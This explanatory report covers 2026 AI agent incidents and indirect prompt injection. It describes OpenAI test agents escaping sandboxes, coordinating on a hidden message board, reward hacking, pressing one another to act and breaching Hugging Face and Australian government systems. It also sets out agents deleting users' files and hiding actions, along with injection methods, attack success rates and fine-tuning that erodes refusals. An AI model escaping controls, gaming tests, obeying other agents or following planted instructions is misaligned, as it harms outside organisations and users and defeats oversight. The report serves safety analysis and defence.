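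In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files from copies in Dropbox. The agent's mistake was arguably less excusable than the one at PocketOS, since renumbering pages requires no deletion, but the loss was much smaller because the copies were outside the folder the agent was working in.

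ITPro reports that in March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed an agent's advice without checking it and exposed sensitive user data to employees who were not authorized to see it. ITPro attributes this to human error, but someone who usually gets good advice from an agent may stop checking it. Having a person carry out an agent's advice reduces the risk only if that person has the time and knowledge to disagree with it.

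### When a test reaches someone else's computers

A laboratory test can change nothing outside the test environment if its isolation holds (see the table in the first section), but in 2026 isolation failed repeatedly. The most serious known case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and that OpenAI had cut off many of the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions through an internal service that the sandboxes shared, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with their test.

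Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that roughly 700 agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. No person had told them to.

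OpenAI attributes much of this to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task by means its makers did not intend. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest sometimes tried increasingly risky methods.

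Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. But they had also read a public description of the test, in which a correct answer counts only if the agent reached it in the intended way. So they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy that check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, and the attacks did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, but the necessary information from its monitoring did not reach the people who could act on it. An agent left the first note on a message board on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what those observations meant. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new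 board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and an alert led OpenAI to its own agents only on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several warnings.

Another OpenAI model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during training on 18 June. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*, the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and unpublished statistics but no patients' medical records. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government 30 days later, in a five-paragraph message to a public email address. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company apologised on 29 September.

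At the start of October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had also reached unpublished bushfire statistics in New South Wales in June. Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent* also mentions an apparently failed attempt on Canada's national archive, but nobody has proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible. People disagree about how serious even the confirmed cases were. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incidents "entirely normal" interactions. The broadcaster ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying to reach data at the country's health statistics institute.

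By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. By then, the company had also paused training of its most capable models.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged incidents too. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) mentions a fourth incident. Meta says that an outside testing firm mistakenly left a Meta model connected to the internet, and that the model then changed another company's internal systems.

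Tom's Guide distinguishes between two kinds of incident. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, whereas the other three companies traced their incidents to test environments that people had misconfigured. Checking the network connection before each test could prevent the second kind, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found a route that the company did not know was open. In both kinds, the models attacked real organisations once they could reach them.

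A laboratory that tests a model in an environment with a route to the internet has in effect deployed it. OpenAI used fewer safeguards in these tests than it does in public, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The organisations affected had no contract with OpenAI and no reason to expect its agents, and there was no customer watching who might have complained.

### How the agents influenced one another

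OpenAI intended most of these agents to work alone. When agents really do work alone, a rare discovery stays with the one that makes it. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70,$$

but on average only about one agent gets out. If that agent can post its method where the others will read it, all 1,200 may follow. A test of a single agent would find an escape about once in a thousand runs and would give no hint of this. The 0.1% is an invented figure, but the agents did share their methods in this way. Greenblatt reports that they developed a cheat that worked across the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

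The agents also passed goals to one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather credentials and access that might be useful to the group. In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that its task did not cover real outside systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents not consistently distrusting goals from other agents. However, the group was not well coordinated, and some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to stop.

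OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training in which it allowed agents to cooperate. When it applied its monitoring retrospectively, it found that serious cases became more frequent during one training run. If OpenAI is right, companies that sell teams of cooperating agents may be training them to behave the same way, and closing the agreed channels between agents will not necessarily stop them from communicating.

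Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the incident. The main outside check is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days is enough to read many of the agents' messages, but it is a short time for finding out which part of the training caused the behaviour.

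METR has since called for fuller independent investigations. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Why incident counts give no rate

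Several organisations count incidents involving agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most detailed record. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger kept by Manifold Security, and ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. The security company Cyera, which published *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, has its own count. The largest number comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Scoop*, an Axios article about reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic.

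| Record | What it counts | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna database, cited by ITWeb | Incidents with autonomous agents since 2022 | 30 |
| METR | Steps by agents that were clearly against the user's intention | 44 |
| Manifold Security, cited by IT Brew | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| Cyera | Damage by agents with no attacker involved | 188 |
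| Mills | Problematic steps by frontier models, in tests and in real use | Tens of thousands |

These totals differ widely because they cover different things. METR includes only deliberate departures from what the user wanted, so an agent's deletion of a database through a misunderstanding may not count. The tens of thousands include failed attempts and tests in which companies tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mills's sources say most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

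METR took 18 of its 44 cases from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. The 18 are the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat on its tests. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share mostly reflects how much it publishes, so it is not evidence that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

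In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, METR could include only incidents that somebody had caught, and it says it cannot rule out much worse ones. A Claude model placed the incidents within METR's severity tiers, including incidents that involved Claude models.

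A rate per use would require the number of uses as well as the number of incidents. The count that a database records is roughly

$$\text{recorded incidents} = N \times p \times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of times people use agents, $p$ is the chance of an incident in each use, and $d$ is the chance that someone detects and reports it. If use triples and reporting doubles, the count rises sixfold while agents remain exactly as safe as before. None of these records gives $N$ or $d$, so none can show whether $p$ is rising or falling.

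Companies know how many tests they run, so they can calculate a rate from them. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one test. But Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model could not solve them without escaping, and few users set such tasks. The rates therefore describe artificial situations, while only counts are available for real use. Even a low rate can produce many attempts, since 1.5% of a million runs is 15,000.

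News-based records can also overstate harm if they are not updated, because first reports are often the most alarming. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the press. Its entry on the PocketOS case, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss". That was a fair reading of Crane's post, but Railway recovered the data. Late disclosure, by contrast, makes any count for the most recent months too low. The median delay in Manifold's ledger was 70 days.

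Figures from security companies need particular caution. Cyera and Manifold sell protection against the incidents they count, and high counts help them sell it. Manifold's ledger is still useful because it draws on public reports that others can check, and it shows how little companies disclose. Only 24% of its cases included a full explanation of the cause, and only 12% identified the exact model and version. Surveys are weaker evidence. An analysis by Ping Identity, which sells software for managing logins, found that many businesses adopt agents faster than they can secure them, according to ITPro. That may well be true, but companies that answer such surveys decide for themselves what counts as secure, and they may not be typical.

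### Narrow permissions, confirmation and undo

Each of these safeguards would have interrupted the PocketOS deletion. A token with narrow permissions would not have worked on the live volume, a confirmation step would have held the request, and a delayed deletion would have let Crane reverse it on Friday afternoon.

Narrow permissions are the most reliable safeguard because they work even if nobody is paying attention. But they have to cover every credential the agent can find, not just those it is given. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a token that PocketOS had never given it. Restricting the agent's own account achieves little if a powerful token is left in a file on the same computer. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none of them on disk and allows only a fixed set of operations. An agent that is allowed to delete data can still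 delete the wrong data, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give itself, for instance by text message to the owner. This would probably have saved his database, since a message about deleting the live volume would have been hard to misread. Confirmation works less well when it is routine. If an agent asks before every step and the user reads only one request in five, the user will approve four in five destructive requests without reading them. One reader of Tom's Hardware's report on PocketOS commented that many newer programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. This is only an anecdote, but that setting removes the safeguard completely. It makes sense to ask only before irreversible actions, so that people see few enough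 requests to read them.

The software that asks for confirmation can also fail. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025. This setting should restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan, but an agent had deleted files even though the user had told it to stop.

Undo suits deletions well because it requires no judgement in advance. Abdelwahab summarises Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But the 48-hour delay covers deleting a whole volume. One customer, docrocket-mad, lost data inside a database while the volume remained, and posted about it on Railway's forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing without a backup, and the customer then asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS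 had received.

Undoing an action also depends on someone noticing it in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, long after a 48-hour undo window would have closed. Some actions cannot be undone. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A company can take such images down but cannot recover copies that strangers may have made.

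In addition to capping its assistant's refunds and having an employee approve large ones, the airline from the first section could hold each payment for a day before releasing it. The delay would make an otherwise irreversible action reversible, but every honest customer would wait longer for a refund.

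## Instructions hidden in the material a model reads

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database went wrong without outside influence, but an outsider can also steer an agent by leaving instructions in something the model will read. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. It requires no password or access to the product, and it is possible because of the way a model takes in text.

### One stream of text

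A model receives a single sequence of text, which the builder's software assembles from the system prompt, the user's message and any tool results, with markers between the parts. Training teaches the model to follow the system prompt and the user rather than tool results, but this is a learned tendency that the format does not enforce. A standard language model has no equivalent of the separate channel through which a database program can accept a customer's name without ever treating it as a command.

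Hidden instructions matter little in a plain chatbot, where the user writes everything except the system prompt. A user who adds a manipulative instruction may get around a refusal, but they cannot turn the assistant against somebody else. When the model reads mail, web pages or shared files, an instruction in that material can harm someone its writer has never met.

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read mail and edit a calendar. A florist's newsletter includes an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any software that reads the message to add the spring sale to the calendar.

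1. The worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
2. The model calls the mail tool, and the software returns the text of twelve messages. The white sentence is now ordinary text like the rest.
3. The model's input contains one request from the worker and another from the florist.
4. The model returns a call to the calendar tool. The format is correct and the assistant has permission to edit the calendar, so the software runs it.
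5. The model writes a summary of the twelve messages and does not mention the new entry.

An unwanted calendar entry does no damage, but the same steps work for worse instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry, with a hidden instruction to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. In both cases, the last step is a normal-looking reply that keeps the user from finding out.

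### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers already knew that users could override a model's instructions by typing new ones. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a product retrieves text from elsewhere, other people can override its instructions remotely by hiding new ones in that text. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

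Researchers tested hidden instructions on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They put the instructions in parts of a page that visitors do not see, and kept the pages on their own computers so that the public would not encounter them. In one session, the hidden instructions were to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. After answering a question about the weather, the assistant asked about the user's plans for the next day, then about their job, and then whether they wrote under their own name. It then offered a link with a scrambled version of the name in its address. Opening the link would have passed the name to whoever ran the site. The hidden instructions did not specify any of these tactics.

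At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed the same kind of text when it read it on a web page. A filter on its output deleted clearly forbidden answers while they were still being written, but the assistant kept following the hidden text when the user asked further questions.

The researchers also attacked GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. An instruction in a comment in an imported package could change the suggestions, but the attack was fragile and much less effective in larger projects.

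Their list of possible harms has held up well:

- *Information gathering*: the model passes on private data, or persuades the user to reveal it.
- *Fraud*: the model presents a scam as a trustworthy recommendation.
- *Intrusion*: the attacker gains lasting control, for instance by having the model save the instruction in its long-term memory and read it again in later sessions.
- *Malware*: the model spreads malicious links, or spreads the instruction itself.
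- *Manipulated content*: the model gives false summaries, or hides particular sources.
- *Availability*: the model becomes slow or useless.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks could work but did not measure how often they did. They ran several of the demonstrations on mock applications they had built. Companies have since connected models to many more real tools.

### An attack on a working shop

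OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successful attack on a product in use. Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs, ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI attacked it with GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy of Vendy, on which it could try an attack, watch the tool calls and revise.

GPT-Red then used the result against the real agent and achieved all three goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and in July 2026 new safeguards were in testing.

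Whether this counts as direct or indirect injection depends on whom the agent works for. A vending agent works for the shop but must read messages from customers, whom it should not trust. The customer who lost an order had no part in the exchange. The airline's refund assistant is in the same position as the vending agent, since it has to read complaints and uploaded documents from people who want money.

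### Injected text that spreads

Greshake and colleagues built mock applications, including a mail assistant. It received a message containing an instruction, looked through the user's address book and forwarded the message to the people in it. Any similar assistant that read the copy could do the same, so the message could spread like a computer worm.

Whether such a worm grows or dies out depends roughly on

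$$R = k \times p,$$

where $k$ is the number of other assistants that read each compromised assistant's messages, and $p$ is the share of those that obey and pass the text on. If each assistant reaches 100 others and 2% obey, $R$ is 2, and the tenth round of copying alone compromises about 1,000 assistants. If only 0.5% obey, $R$ is 0.5 and the worm soon dies out. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores assistants that receive the text twice. But it shows why a reduction from 2% to 0.5%, which a single user would hardly notice, could matter a great deal once agents write to one another.

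In the Hugging Face incident, agents passed methods and goals to one another through a message board. OpenAI has since built a test for this, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model. The test gives an agent a browsing task and no internet connection, but it can reach a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

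OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. The test also measures only whether an agent obeys a planted message, while a worm spreads only if the agent also passes the message on.

### What the developers measure

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. In spring 2026 developers reported it so differently that VentureBeat found no two of four companies' disclosures comparable. Anthropic's was the most detailed. For Claude Opus 4.8, professional attackers had ten tries in each of 129 web environments. When the model ran as a browser agent with extended thinking, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In a separate test of coding agents, the rates were 7.03% without safeguards and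 2.09% with them.

The safeguards are separate software around the model. Anthropic includes them in its own browser products, but developers who use the model through its API do not get them. The 0.5% figure therefore does not apply to those developers' products unless they have added comparable protection.

Newer models need the safeguards less. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 lowered the browser rate without safeguards to 3.70%. The rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, so a company's higher-ranked models are not always more robust. Extended thinking has no consistent effect. It raised the rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% but lowered it slightly for Opus 5, from 4.30% to 3.70%.

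Gray Swan, a company that runs security competitions for AI models, supplies a test that several developers now use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the test results from Anthropic's system card. The calculation behind the last column is explained below.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within fifteen | Within fifteen, if attempts were independent |
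|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% within fifteen attempts, but the table omits this figure because the two companies evidently ran different tests. OpenAI gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison, whereas Anthropic gives 20.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and, according to TechFeed, Anthropic used 1,130. A rough comparison is still possible through Sol, which both companies tested. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's, which suggests that Opus 5 is still the harder of the two to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published two days before Astra's, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan test.

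Which model best resists attack can depend on the test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan test, where attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in 20.0% of cases against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

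### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen separate chances

If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

If the 15 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be $1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%$ for Opus 5 and $1 - 0.969^{15} \approx 37.6\%$ for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured figures are lower, at 2.0% and 20.0%, so the attempts are not independent.

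The likely reason is that the scenarios differ. Suppose attacks on Sol never work in four-fifths of the scenarios and succeed 15.5% of the time in the remaining fifth. The average for one attempt is then $0.2 \times 15.5\% = 3.1\%$, exactly as measured. Within fifteen attempts, the average is

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.845^{15}) \approx 18\%,$$

which is close to the measured 20.0%. In this example, attackers get through 92% of the time in the weak scenarios and never in the others.

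The split is invented, but differences between scenarios matter to a builder, whose product will resemble one scenario more than the average. If the model is weak in that scenario, a persistent attacker will probably succeed, even if the model's average is good. VentureBeat reports a large difference between scenarios for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

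### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks consists of texts written against earlier models. Developers can train a new model to resist those texts and similar ones, which raises its score whether or not it resists anything new. A real attacker who fails can read the response, change the wording and try again.

OpenAI reports that in a copy of an earlier Gray Swan competition, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. The target model and the scenarios were the same, so the difference came from the attacker. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After further training, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. Training can therefore make a particular attack much less effective, but a test set built before the attack was discovered would not have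 revealed the weakness.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

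The researchers then tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model also worked on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, but none that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks that beat a weak model can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

The figures for Opus 4.5 also show how little a success rate means without a description of the attacker:

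- In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded.
- When the researchers used only attacks that had already beaten some model, 2.5% succeeded.
- In another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded and the rate within 100 attempts was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.
- Against an adaptive attacker that Anthropic built for browser agents, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

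Some features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. The vending machine case shows that an attacker can make up for some missing knowledge by practising on a copy. But OpenAI helped GPT-Red get its copy, and most criminals would have to build their own.

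### How close the problem is to a solution

The best evidence that some products are nearly safe comes from Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios when the model ran with Auto Mode, a setting in products such as Claude Cowork. Auto Mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model processes it and blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attacker has to get past both added layers.

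Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users do, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/129 \approx 2.3\%$ at the usual 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and an attacker will look for situations that the test left out.

Security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the Opus 5 results but maintains that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case". The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the paper behind his claim deals with jailbreaks that users type, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is a good one, because the problem arises from current models reading all text as a single stream, and nobody has shown that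 every possible model must do so. But it does little to help developers who have to use the models now on sale.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Schneier himself says that blocking is getting much better in specific cases, and Anthropic's result is one of those cases. But nobody offers the kind of guarantee a database program can give, and an attacker needs only one wording that works. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk", and an agent that handles thousands of messages gives attackers many chances. It is therefore sensible to design a product assuming that an injection will sometimes succeed.

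### Keeping private data, strangers' text and outgoing messages apart

To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs an agent that can read text the attacker wrote, access private data, and send information out. One design rule is never to let an agent do all three at once. The model may still obey a planted instruction, but the attacker can't use it to steal private data.

The rule greatly limits what the office worker's mail assistant can do. Without strangers' text, it can read only messages from colleagues. Without private data, it cannot consult old correspondence or the calendar. Without outgoing messages, it can draft a reply, but the worker has to send it. The last option limits the assistant least, but it removes much of the reason for having an agent. OpenAI similarly writes that a model that does less is harder to attack, "but that is not useful robustness".

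Stopping an assistant from sending data out is also harder than it looks. Greshake and colleagues noted that a search query or a request for a web page can carry data to an attacker, because the address can contain the stolen text. An assistant that cannot send email can therefore still leak data if it can open links.

Builders can soften the rule by applying it only when all three are present. For instance, the software could disable outgoing tools once the agent has read a stranger's message, or ask the user before sending anything out. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI feature, Safe Url, that shows the user the exact information about to go to a third party and sends it only if the user confirms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as a deterministic defence based on information flow control. In general, this technique labels each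 piece of data, for example as "private" or "untrusted", keeps the labels as software processes the data, and blocks any action they forbid. It does not depend on the model recognising an attack, but somebody has to write rules that let legitimate work through.

The rule mainly protects private data. An injected instruction can also delete a file, hide a deadline or change a price without sending any private data anywhere, so limits on permissions and a way to undo actions are still necessary.

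The airline's refund assistant cannot easily follow the rule, because it must read customers' letters, look up bookings and pay refunds. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what a system does next. The airline could have one model, with no tools, read the letter and fill in a form with a booking number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code, with no access to the letter, would check the form against the airline's records and refund policy. At worst, an injected sentence could then produce a false claim, which a dishonest customer could make anyway. Customers whose complaints do not fit the form would need an employee to read their letters.

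## Faults shared across products and harm to people who are not users

When the vending agent in the previous section cancelled a customer's order, it harmed someone who had no part in the conversation. Such harm can also occur without an attacker, when an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people. A job applicant does not choose the model that scores the application, cannot read its instructions, and may not know that a model is involved.

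### Who sees what

A product that screens résumés, for example, involves a developer, a builder, an *operator* and an applicant, in that order. "Operator" here means the employer that buys and runs the tool, although Anthropic uses the word for the builder.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training methods and tests, and some of the traffic from builders | The model, and which builders may use it | The vacancy, and who got the job |
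| Builder | The system prompt, any training it has added, and the scores | All of these, and the choice of model | How the developer trained the model, and how well the new employees work |
| Operator | The vacancy, the shortlist, and the later work of the people it hires | The criteria, the cut-off score, and whether staff read rejected applications | The model's training, and how rejected applicants would have worked |
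| Applicant | The application and the reply | Where else to apply | Whether a model read the application, and whether other employers use the same one |

An employer eventually notices a bad hire, but its records don't show when it has wrongly rejected someone. The operator is therefore least likely to discover the mistakes that hurt applicants most. None of the four normally sees that ten employers have turned down the same person. A builder that sells to all ten could detect this if its contracts let it combine their data.

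Developers publish little that would fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the 2025 index, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card written for the agent rather than for the underlying model. Platforms on which businesses set up their own agents disclosed the least, with 66% of safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. For 21 agents, the researchers found no default practice of telling users or outsiders that they were dealing with an AI.

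These figures, like the rest of the index, cover only what companies have made public. The year before, Casper and colleagues found published internal safety evaluations for 5 of 67 systems and external evaluations for 6. The share with internal results looks higher in the later index, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the 2025 edition concentrated on widely used products, and large companies publish more. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), presents that edition as its latest.

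Staufer and colleagues warn that a system card for the model alone can give regulators and buyers false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and the degree of autonomy that a builder adds. The GAP benchmark showed that the system prompt alone can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Some builders also change the model itself.

### When a builder retrains the model

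*Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. An airline might use a few thousand past complaints, each with a good reply, so that the model learns the company's rules and tone. This produces a new model that the developer's published tests did not cover.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested both on 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary datasets of instructions and helpful answers, which an honest builder might use, also weakened refusals, though less. The researchers suggest that new training may overwrite what the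 model learned in safety training, or upset a balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

Both of those models are now old, but the effect persists. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found a substantial loss of safety, though smaller than after training on harmful data. The paper also proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves much more of the refusal behaviour.

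*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Paramkusham fine-tuned three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial material, then gave them 200 harmful requests. The models that had received safety training complied with 3.3 percentage points more of the requests on average. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2-2B after training on medical data. That model also scored 5.6 to 6.9 points lower on a test of truthfulness after medical and financial training.

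Paramkusham's scoring program looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and initially recognised only the straight apostrophe. Llama 3.2 often used a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as compliance and inflated the model's compliance rate several-fold. Other studies that rely on keyword lists may contain the same error. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, which avoids this problem.

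Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the general models they were built from. Safety improved in UltraMedical but worsened in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six measures, including handling of contradictory information and fairness between demographic groups.

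A builder therefore cannot tell in advance what fine-tuning will do to safety, and has to test the model again afterwards. *SafeTune* (2026), which offers software for such tests, says the builder who did the fine-tuning is best placed to measure and repair the damage. But obvious repairs can fail. When Paramkusham mixed examples of safe answers into the training data, compliance with harmful requests rose by another 9.6 points on average. All the recent results come from open models, so they may not apply to the closed models that most agents in the index use.

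### Ten rejections with one cause

Fine-tuning creates faults specific to one product. A fault in a model shared by many products can be worse for the people it affects, even if it is no more common.

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is

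$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same tool and it judges the application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten.

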